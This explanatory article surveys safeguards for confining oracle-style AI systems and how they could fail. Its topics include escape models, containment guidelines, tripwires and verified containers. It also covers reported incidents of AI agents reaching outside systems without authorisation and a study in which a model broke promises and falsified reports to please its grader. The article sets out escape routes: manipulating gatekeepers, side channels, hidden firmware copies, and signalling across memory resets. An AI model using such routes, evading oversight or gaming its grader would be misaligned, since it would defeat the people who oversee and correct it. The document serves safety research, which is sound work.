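# Safeguards for confined superintelligent question-answering systems, and how they could fail

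## What an oracle is and why confinement needs further layers

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system meant to affect the world only by answering questions. It controls no machinery, holds no money and has no internet connection, and people decide what to do with its answers. The idea grew out of worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. A system able to find new medicines might also pursue goals that its makers never intended. Restricting it to answering questions looks like a way to get the medicines without handing over control. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is the main early analysis of the proposal. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

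Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, compares oracles with two other kinds of system. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. If asked about malaria, an oracle would describe a way to end it. A genie would act to end it if ordered to, and a sovereign might work on malaria, or something else entirely, without being asked. Bostrom thinks each kind could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle whose readers follow its plans to the letter is in effect a genie. But the oracle design leaves it to a person to carry out the plan, and that person can refuse.

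A system that only answers questions may still need goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that finding an answer is itself purposeful work, because the system has to decide what to learn, how to reason, and which of an enormous number of possible responses to give. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that high ability without goals is possible in theory, but they add that a language model answering questions in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are text. Even if its only goal were to reduce its future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable and to steer users towards questions with predictable answers.

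Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, hope to train a system that never develops preferences about outcomes. They contrast this with older oracle research, which tried to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed. Most of the safeguards in the literature come from that older research and assume that the confined system may have goals.

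### What a perfect box leaves open

Confinement, or boxing, means surrounding the system with physical and software barriers so that the answer channel is its only route to the outside. Even if the barriers work perfectly, "the AI can affect the world through its answers," as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Engineers cannot close this route, because an answer that changed nobody's behaviour would be worthless.

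Gatekeepers are the people who read the oracle's answers or can decide to loosen its confinement. A capable system could manipulate them through persuasion, feigned goodwill, bribery or blackmail. In informal role-plays, even human players cast as the AI have talked gatekeepers into releasing them. Armstrong (2013) adds in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that an oracle could hand over brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. All of these count as escape, which here means any outcome where the system gains influence beyond answering, whether it breaks out by technical means or people grant it that influence.

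Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 candidate compounds and enough money to test one of them as a medicine this year. It asks a confined oracle which one to test, and the research director, who acts as gatekeeper, reads the reply. The oracle names compound 613, so the laboratory makes a batch, starts the trials and shelves the other 1,023. The oracle has taken no physical action, but its one-number answer has determined what dozens of people will do for a year. If the compound works, the director will probably trust the next answer more and may ask for longer ones. Because the other compounds remain untested, the laboratory has no direct way to tell whether 613 was the best candidate or only a good enough one that the oracle chose for some other reason.

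This kind of influence does not require bad motives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an oracle honestly trying to be accurate can still change the probability of an event by predicting it. If investors learn that the oracle favours compound 613, they may pay for a larger and better-run trial than any other compound would have received, which would make the prediction more likely to come true.

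### The escape model

Armstrong and O'Rourke strip the problem down to a single choice. They describe it as a Markov decision process, a standard formal model that lists the states a system can be in, the actions open to it and the reward that each action brings. The oracle starts in the state just after someone has asked a question. It then picks one output from the set

{o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}.

Each ordinary output oᵢ ends the run with some ordinary reward. The output e leads, sooner or later, to the oracle's release, and release earns the highest reward available:

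R(e) > R(oᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

A system that maximises reward therefore picks e, which rules out several natural fixes. Increasing the reward for a good compound raises R(oᵢ), but by assumption never above R(e). Making dangerous outputs rare does not help either, because a system that can identify the one dangerous output among a million will still pick it. In the laboratory, the ordinary outputs are the 1,024 compound numbers. The escape output might be a paragraph that persuades the director to connect the machine to the laboratory's network. It might also be one of the compound numbers, if testing that compound would eventually lead to the machine's release.

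The model shows where a designer could intervene. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance, from which its designers have tried to exclude e. A counterfactual oracle can still choose e, but it receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so escaping would earn it no reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an escape output exists, that the system can find it, and that it values release above everything else. They do so because nobody knows how powerful AI systems could become, how best to model them, how easily answers alone could manipulate people, or how careful those people would be. A safeguard that holds against an arbitrarily intelligent system determined to escape should also hold against a weaker or less determined one. Security engineers reason similarly when they design for an attacker who already knows how the system works.

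The assumption ignores the probability that a real system would have no interest in release, fail to find e, or judge the attempt too risky. It also treats protection as all-or-nothing. A precaution that cut the chance of a successful escape from one in two to one in a hundred would look worthless, because e would still be available and would still give the highest reward. The model is therefore good for testing designs that claim to remove the incentive completely, but poor for measuring partial protection.

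The model may even understate the risk in one respect, because it assumes that the system pursues the reward its designers defined, so that changing the reward changes the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues worry about goals that arise during training, that nobody specified, and that may not show in the system's stated outputs. If a system had such goals, setting the official reward for escape to zero would do much less to prevent escape than the model implies. The argument that the hardest case covers the easy ones is convincing for differences in ability but weaker for differences in motive.

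### Three families of safeguard

The proposals in *Thinking inside the box* fall into three families, which Armstrong sets out in his shorter companion paper.

Capability control limits what the system can do, know or transmit. It includes the physical box, limits on the length of answers, restrictions on what the system learns about the world, and wiping its memory after each question. In the escape model, these measures remove e from the system's options or make it harder to find.

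Motivational control tries to shape what the system pursues, so that it has no reason to escape. Designers might write explicit rules, specify a utility function (a formula that ranks outcomes), or train the system through rewards and human feedback. Armstrong saw a trade-off between the last two. Feedback can teach a system things that nobody knows how to spell out, but it is then hard to check what the system has learned, while a utility function is easier to check but far harder to write. He also warned that feedback teaches a system to model the people who give the rewards, which is the skill gatekeepers have most reason to fear. Developers of large language models have since relied heavily on feedback, so the usual method is now the one that is hardest to check.

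The remaining family of safeguards, checks and balances, tries to catch misbehaviour early rather than limit the oracle's abilities or change its motives. Operators can test a random sample of answers, or put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate with each other. The threat of detection may also deter misbehaviour, so checks overlap with motivational control.

Armstrong thought that, of the three, motivation had the most room for progress. He judged that engineers already had a good idea of how to do capability control, and that checks were "probably too uncertain to rely on". He acknowledged that designers who completely solved the motivation problem for an oracle could most likely solve it for an unrestricted AI too, and would then not need the oracle. The case for stacking safeguards rests on the expectation that designers will solve the problem only in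 part.

### The case for imperfect layers

In this literature, a layer is a safeguard added to confinement and meant to help even if other safeguards fail. Armstrong argued that "precautions are useful, even if they are imperfect", in answer to the objection that a superintelligent oracle will talk its way out regardless, so the effort would be better spent on preventing general AI from being built. He added that the world was unlikely to give up AI research in any case. A good physical box stops every escape that does not pass through a person, and a machine with access to a factory would have many such escape routes. Other layers also depend on boxing. For example, shortening a system's answers achieves little if it has many other ways to reach the outside.

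This reply is hard to reconcile with the worst-case model that Armstrong later built with O'Rourke. Closing all routes but one does nothing to contain a system that can find and use any remaining route. Imperfect layers help against less capable systems, such as one that misses some routes or lies with occasional inconsistencies. They help less if the condition that defeats one layer also defeats the next. The argument for layering is therefore strongest for systems somewhat beyond human ability and weakens as the gap grows.

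Armstrong also argued that a safe oracle should be easier to specify than a safe autonomous system. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and various religious groups each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the results would differ wildly. But they would all describe a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. As a rough measure of difficulty, Armstrong used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Because human values take so long to describe, he estimated that safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle, though he advised readers not to take the estimate too literally.

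One objection is that the shared description avoids values only by omitting part of what "safe" means. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) considers an oracle that should help people defend themselves without helping potential attackers. The paper notes that such an oracle presupposes some success at value alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on the values people intend. An accurate account of what 1,024 compounds do to the human body could help a poisoner as well as a physician. Armstrong's rival groups would agree about what they want from their own oracle but disagree about which questions other groups' oracles should refuse.

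A defender of the argument can reply that this is a problem about who gets to ask, which people can handle outside the machine. That seems right, but it supports only a narrower claim about the system itself. Even the part that is free of values is hard to write down briefly. In Armstrong's own discussion of rules, a definition of "staying in" the box must let waste heat out while forbidding the system to build a laser that blasts the outside, and a definition of "the system" must cover modified copies of its code. The comparison with autonomous AI probably still holds, but the difference is probably not many orders of magnitude.

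### How present systems differ

The leading AI systems of 2026 are mostly not oracles. Developers give them tools to write and run code, operate other software and work through long tasks while nobody reads each step. Genewein and colleagues expect this trend to continue, because human review is slow and expensive and there is constant economic pressure to remove it. They also describe how groups of such agents, given a goal, an automatic evaluator and plenty of computing power, have regularly begun to coordinate and to try unplanned solutions when the standard ones failed, in some cases opening communication channels that nobody intended. In an oracle, an unplanned channel would mean that confinement had failed. Such channels are harder to spot in an agent, because it needs some open channels to do its job.

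Confinement is therefore largely a choice about how to use a model. The laboratory could take a model that works elsewhere as an agent, remove its tools, clear its memory between questions and send its output only to the director. But it cannot make that choice for other developers. Mattsson and colleagues doubt that an oracle would remain isolated and the only one of its kind for long, since building one is evidence that others can be built, and their owners may prefer to leave the tools connected.

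## Isolating the machine and verifying its container

A developer who runs a model as an oracle first isolates the hardware. The machine has no network cable or radio, an arrangement security engineers call an air gap. It controls no manipulators, meaning robot arms, laboratory instruments or anything else that could move matter. The operators return it to a saved starting state after each answer.

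### Why simple barriers suit a clever prisoner

An inert barrier, such as a wall or a missing cable, takes no input, so it has no unexpected reactions for the confined system to discover. An elaborate barrier, such as a program that inspects outgoing messages and blocks the suspicious ones, has to process what the system sends. For some inputs, the program will do things its authors never foresaw, and a system cleverer than those authors is well placed to find such an input. The ban on manipulators follows the same reasoning, because intelligence is of little use against a wall without a way to exert physical force.

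For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws for entries on sandboxes and virtual machines, which engineers use to run untrusted programs in a restricted environment. In every major product they looked at, researchers had discovered critical flaws within the previous two years, and new ones kept appearing at a rate that suggested many more remained. Babcock et al. saw no reason to think that any of these products would hold against an intelligence greater than ours.

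Inert barriers cannot detect probing, so a system can test them indefinitely without raising an alarm. They also have physical properties that a designer may overlook. A computer without a radio still draws power and gives off electrical noise, and Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that a system could use such side effects to signal to the outside. They considered the more exotic attacks of this kind less pressing than ordinary software flaws.

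Large models run on complicated hardware, so a realistic design has to combine software and physical barriers. *Guillotine* (2025) proposes a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. It would be developed together with the processors, memory and network cards, so that the confined model has less opportunity to study it. The proposal adds physical fail-safes, including a mechanism that disconnects the network cables and, at the extreme, flooding the data centre. These would still work if every software barrier failed, provided that something or somebody triggered them in time.

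### What a reset erases

Resetting the oracle to its starting state after every answer erases what it has learned about its gatekeepers and from failed attempts to get past its barriers. Without resets, it could study the gatekeepers for months and learn which arguments persuade them and which make them suspicious. It could also spread a plan over many answers that each look harmless.

A reset can't prevent harm done within a single answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's escape model, the oracle needs only one output to escape, so wiping its memory afterwards comes too late. A reset also doesn't remove what training put into the saved state, so a system that knew a great deal about human psychology before its first question will know just as much before its second.

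The operators' questions can also carry information from one run to the next. If the director's next question begins by explaining that compound 613 failed in its second month, the oracle can infer that it recommended 613 in an earlier run. If it expected the follow-up during that run, it could have used its answer to pass information forward. Even without a message, the oracle will tend to reason alike in two runs from the same starting state, so in each run it can guess what it would plan in the other. Operators could word every question without revealing that any came before, but the oracle would then lose the trial results it most needs.

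Finally, the reset has to cover every place the system could store a copy of itself. Babcock and colleagues warn that a system might leave dormant copies in firmware, the low-level code stored inside hardware components. Restoring only the main memory would leave those copies in place.

### The containment guidelines

Babcock and colleagues call confinement "containment". Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), defined the task as preventing an artificial general intelligence (AGI) from tampering with its environment without authorisation, and ensuring that researchers can trust what they observe during tests. The second requirement is why they do not think an air gap is enough. A machine cut off from the internet can still falsify its test results, interfere with the monitoring system or alter the hardware it runs on, so researchers who rely on those results could be misled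 into releasing it.

The guidelines divide the work into seven problems: modelling the threat, trading security against usability, choosing concrete mechanisms, managing sensitive information, dealing with human factors, setting tripwires, and ensuring that the system degrades gracefully when a part fails. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that the confined system would be superintelligent and prescribed measures so burdensome that no competitive project would adopt them. Babcock and colleagues therefore distinguished three levels.

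| Level | Intended for | Examples | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Projects that do not expect to build general AI soon | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines | Little effort to set up or use |
| Medium | Systems that might reach human level | Clearing what the system has learned about its researchers, outside supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware | Modest, within the same order of magnitude of cost |
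| Heavy | Superintelligent systems | A few yes-or-no answers released in shuffled order, computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, a very remote site | High enough to make a competitor fall behind |

They advise combining different kinds of confinement mechanisms. Two virtual machines are likely to share weaknesses, while a virtual machine inside an air gap forces an attacker to solve two different problems. They picture the barriers as nested, so that a system can examine an outer barrier only after breaking the inner ones. Intrusion detectors placed further out can shut the system down before it reaches the outer barrier.

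These detectors are one type of tripwire, a monitor that stops the system when something looks wrong. The guidelines separate technical tripwires, which watch for events such as a program modifying itself, from semantic ones, which look for signs in the system's reasoning that it plans to deceive its developers. They recommend starting with technical ones because nobody knew in 2017 what algorithms an advanced system would use. They also warn that developers might switch off a tripwire after a few false alarms.

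People cause several of the remaining problems. An employee might release the system for ideological reasons, and a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. But few people need direct contact with the machine, so it is practical to screen and train them. Another proposed safeguard is to restrict what the system learns about its surroundings, possibly by letting it interact only with a virtual environment. This conflicts with teaching the system what people value, because the same information helps it manipulate them.

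The guidelines describe containment as a tool for testing systems until researchers can give them safer goals, and "not a long-term solution for AI safety". Operators who plan to confine an oracle permanently would need more from these mechanisms than they are meant to provide.

### Why no general test for harm can exist

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether running it would do harm. Such a procedure would have made testing inside the box easier.

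A hypothetical function, Harm(R, D), takes a program R and its input D, which for a superintelligence would include the state of the world. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. It must always finish and always be right. A second function, Control(R, D), runs the program only when Harm returns FALSE.

The proof rests on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. Roughly, if such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that asks it for a verdict on that very program and then does the opposite. The argument about harm goes as follows:

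1. Suppose that Harm exists and works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T stops on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation, where T can hurt nobody, and then carries out some explicitly harmful action.
4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
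5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer TRUE means that T stops on I, and FALSE means that it does not.
6. Harm has now solved the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

These steps do not depend on the nature of harm. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same difficulty affects every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could simulate any program and could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that nobody can compute a general solution to containment and that any practical test will, at best, have a small error rate. They also doubt that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified, could help. They think it works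 only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to solve society's hardest problems could not work under those restrictions.

The paper attracted wide press coverage, and the following month the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers need to know about a particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have verified software as complex as an operating system. The original paper also assumes that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, but CSER answers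 that designers could build one that does not.

CSER is right about the logic. Alfonseca and colleagues also require Control to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one, which no program can do in general. The theorem does not rule out a cautious checker that refuses whatever it cannot prove safe. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs but need never pass a harmful one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents by requiring each action they request to come with a proof that it respects a stated constraint. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical, and its validity does not depend on who found it or how.

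CSER's reply does less to show that anyone could verify a superintelligence itself. As CSER concedes, a program that is predictable in principle may still be too complex to predict in practice. "Harm" is also hard to define precisely enough for a proof, since whether an answer hurts anyone depends on what its readers do with it. A container is much easier to verify. Suppose the laboratory's container accepts whatever the oracle produces, displays it if it is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and otherwise displays nothing. A proof that only those numbers can appear has two short cases. The proof holds whether or not the oracle's program would ever stop, because a program that runs forever displays nothing.

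### Proving the container correct

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply this approach to the software through which AI agents act. This software receives a model's requests, such as reading a file or using a tool, and carries them out or refuses. Moon and Varshney make no assumptions about the model. In their proofs, it is a procedure with no contents that may return any action the interface can express, in any order, as if an adversary of unlimited skill were choosing. They prove that the container obeys its policy for every such action. The policy may refuse an action, and a refusal counts as an event with no outside effect.

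To get there they describe the container twice. An abstract model sets out how a compliant container would behave, and an operational model describes the software's actual working. Their soundness theorem has two conditions:

- Every step of the abstract model complies with the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
- The operational model never departs from the abstract one. The two start in matching states, and for each step the operational model can take, the abstract model has a step with the same action, a matching outside effect and a matching final state. If the abstract step complies with the policy, so does its counterpart.

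Every step of the operational model therefore complies, no matter how the AI chooses its actions. The proof is by induction. The two models match at the start, and the second condition keeps them matched after each action, so every run of the operational model corresponds to an abstract run with the same actions. The first condition guarantees that the abstract run complies, and its compliance carries over to the operational run at each step.

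As a demonstration, Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs automatically, to verify PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The interface offered four kinds of action. The policy let an agent read files only inside one designated folder, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

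The theorem covers real effects only if every effect the AI can have on the outside passes through the verified interface and appears in the model, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. A flaw in the operating system or a hardware fault could provide another way out, which the proof would not cover. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified software inside an ordinary sandbox, which limits the damage from such flaws.

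They also say that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the theorem, which already allows for the worst possible choice of actions. It is less true of the protection as a whole, because a more capable system is more likely to find any gap that effect exclusivity does not cover. Verification closes one route by which intelligence could help the system escape, but simpler barriers have to block the others.

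A policy can also fail to express what its writers meant. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, and tested the model that drafted the safety property both with and without access to the software's code. In one test, the policy template had no entry for the kind of information the software handled. With access to the code, the model left the nearest entry blank, and the resulting safety statement was true only because it applied to nothing. It still passed all three of Moon and Varshney's quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. They propose a further check for such empty statements.

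How useful a proof is depends mainly on how narrow the interface is. If the interface lets a system run any command it likes, proving that all actions pass through it achieves almost nothing. An oracle is close to the ideal case because its container has to permit only one kind of action, delivering an answer. But Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee, because those depend on what an answer means. A verified container could stop the oracle from writing to the laboratory's database, but it would still display "613" if the oracle had picked that compound to mislead the director.

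### Isolation in practice

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The assessment described four incidents in which the company's AI agents gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything either. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching the records of about 141,000 test runs. It did not identify the fourth, from January, until August. Operators cannot tell an accidentally missing barrier from a working one unless somebody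 tests it.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor each run as it happens. It believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended, which supports the case for plain physical separation. The incidents also show the importance of effect exclusivity. Even a flawless proof about the official interface would have offered no protection, because the agents had another route to the outside.

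Checking the configuration would not always have been enough. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic responded by moving its riskiest internal tests into stronger sandboxes and having its models look for weaknesses in them. Even so, its rules for partners allow each test environment one live connection, to the servers that run the model, so these environments have no true air gap. An oracle's operators could avoid this exception by putting those servers inside the sealed room, although for the largest models the room would have to be a data centre.

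## Training a system with no stake in what its answers cause

Neither an air gap nor a verified container affects how an oracle chooses among the answers it may give. Designers would therefore like an oracle whose choice of answer does not depend on what that answer would cause. Such an oracle could still predict those effects accurately when asked, including how investors will react to its recommendation. But it should recommend the same compound whether the announcement would lead the laboratory to expand the machine, shut it down or leave it alone. In the escape model, release would have no value to such a system, so it would have no reason to look for the escape output.

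### Rules, discounting and indifference

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered restricting the oracle with rules about space and time. A spatial rule would forbid it to influence anything outside its box except through its answers. A time rule would make it disregard everything that happens after a deadline, such as the end of the day. Volumes and durations are easier to define than harm or honesty, although even "staying in the box" needed awkward exceptions. The larger weakness is the exception for answers, because the oracle could still influence the world through what it tells people, as it could from a perfect box. The deadline limits what the oracle aims at, but an answer that persuades the director by evening can have effects for years.

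Heavy discounting replaces the sharp deadline with a gradual one by making later rewards count for less. If each day of delay halves a reward's value, a reward 30 days away is worth 1/2³⁰, or about a billionth, of the same reward today. An oracle that needed a month to bring about its release would try only if release were worth more than a billion ordinary rewards. This discourages slow plans but not fast ones, and a very capable system might need only one conversation. Discounting also makes the oracle careless about later damage. In the laboratory, the trial of compound 613 takes years, so a reward based on its result would be worth almost nothing to the oracle. The designers would have to reward something that happens soon after the answer, such as the director's opinion of it.

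Calculated indifference targets a particular event. Suppose the designers want the oracle not to care whether the director connects it to the network. Call that event X, and let U be the oracle's original utility function. The designers replace U with a new function V:

V = U, if X does not happen

V = U + E[U | not X] − E[U | X], if X happens

Here E[U | X] is the utility the oracle would expect if X happened. If it expects 10 without the connection and 1,000 with it, a correction of −990 leaves it expecting 10 either way, so it gains nothing by making the connection more or less likely.

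The correction covers only the event that the designers defined. If the director copies the oracle to a disk and carries it to a networked computer, and the definition of X omits this, the oracle keeps the full 1,000. The estimates must also be right. If the designers had estimated the value of connection at 900, the oracle would still gain 100 from it. Because the correction is a fixed amount, it does not affect the oracle's behaviour once X has happened. An oracle that somebody connects by accident will use the network as ambitiously as if the designers had never changed its utility. Similarly, an oracle that is indifferent to being switched off has no reason to keep the switch in working order. The next section describes the counterfactual reward, which applies the same idea to the event that people read the answer.

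### Training on approval

Rules, discount rates and corrected utilities all require designers to write a goal into the system. Developers of current models instead have people or automated graders score the models' outputs, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen behaviour that scores highly. But a score is itself a consequence of the answer. Bengio and colleagues count human feedback among the methods that reward outputs for their effect on the evaluator. The oracle might earn the director's approval by choosing the best compound, or by choosing one the director already favoured and leaving out reasons to doubt it. If the director cannot distinguish the two behaviours, training reinforces both.

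This is hard to detect, because a model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell the two apart. They changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed to match.

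They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded some feature, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while another authority wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is a simple difference:

grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader wants it and the other authority does not) − (rate when the other authority wants it and the grader does not)

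A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The opposing authority is essential because, in preliminary trials, models assumed that all the authorities wanted the same thing. The team used documents rather than prompt instructions because models often recognise such instructions as a test.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On neutral matters of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The paper then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke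 the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority every time. On three other evaluations, the model trained to please users scored as leaning slightly towards the grader, which the team attributes to weak training of that model. They also measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33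 for the unmodified version.

The o3 trend was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the others. The grader in the documents was also automated, so the experiment does not directly measure how models treat human judges. But it is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model do whatever it believes earns reward, even against its developers' wishes. More training of the same kind may not correct this, since a model that correctly anticipates its grader already gets full marks.

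### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues want to remove this incentive from training. Their design, Scientist AI, consists of a predictor that estimates probabilities and ordinary software that decides what to do with the estimates.

A language model learns to continue what people wrote, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead store most of its training text as claims made by someone. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The training data would record that the company said so on a certain date, but leave open whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements would count as facts. When the predictor explains why someone made a claim, it must always consider that the claim may be true. This is meant to teach it about the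 world rather than about what people tend to say.

The developers then train the predictor, Q, towards a Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that results from starting with a broad initial view of how the world might work and updating it on all the evidence. In symbols, the target for a question y in a context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the initial view, or prior, and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. The training error is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so Q approximates it. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch, and Q estimates how likely they are. Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor as honest if it reports such probabilities without strategy. An honest predictor can still be wrong.

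The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that developers never reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. They must not pick the saved version that performed best after release, for example. If compound 613 fails its trial, developers can add the failure to the dataset for a later training run as an ordinary record, but they cannot use it as a score in the current run. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own announcements.

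A formal version of the requirement uses symmetry. If swapping certain future outcomes would leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training should treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves randomly left or right along a line. Published predictions can nudge the marker. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. It could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry protects against only some targets.

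Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before release. The designers specify a harmful event H, and the software asks Q how likely H is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer when

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) and α is a threshold that the designers choose. If release would raise the chance of H from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the difference is about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. The guardrail does act on consequences, but it does so through an explicit rule that people can inspect. Its estimates come from the same predictor, however, so everything depends on training not producing a predictor that systematically underestimates harm.

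### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of that outcome. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with never answering, by more than a set limit. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training error. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

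R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random settings that training starts from. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of any band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all bands.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions about C and R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing. Nobody can compute either number in practice. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search would not prove it.

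The reason to expect a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They offer the number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But independence is doubtful, because a single false belief, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all the mistakes. They accept in an appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors happen to lie in directions where the predictor can vary widely without changing its training error.

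A small C depends on consequence-invariance, because training that contains no signal about consequences can favour dangerous predictors only through some feature that happens to accompany danger. The wider safety argument also relies on the assumptions that the prior and the data are neutral and that the guardrail would be adequate if it used the exact posterior. The argument concerns harms that need either many errors or very large ones, so it fits a slow campaign of manipulation better than the escape model, where a single output is enough.

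### Objections and exclusions

Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, including Genewein and colleagues' concern that a system trained to reduce its errors will learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that changing the future does not reduce errors on a fixed dataset. Fixing the dataset therefore removes the reward for influencing the world, but a network could still acquire goals that training did not reward.

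They therefore also consider whether a planner with its own aims might develop inside the network. They argue that it could not cause harm without revealing itself in the Explainer's statements or maintaining a coordinated pattern of errors. The bound is meant to show that such patterns are rare. They concede that a system might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. Getting a model to reveal everything it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, is only partly solved.

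Another objection is that most writing consists of claims, so the predictor might learn what people would say about a question rather than the answer. The reply is that one fact can explain many claims from different sources, which is more compact than explaining each claim separately. But a widespread misconception can also explain many similar claims, and Bengio and colleagues treat this part of the argument as an assumption that needs testing.

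Competitors might prefer systems that run experiments and use tools. The proposed answer is to build agents around the predictor and write their goals in software that people can audit. The predictor must not learn from interaction and feedback on results, because that would restore the incentive the design removes. Developers would have to give up the training method behind much of the recent progress in agents, at least for the predictor.

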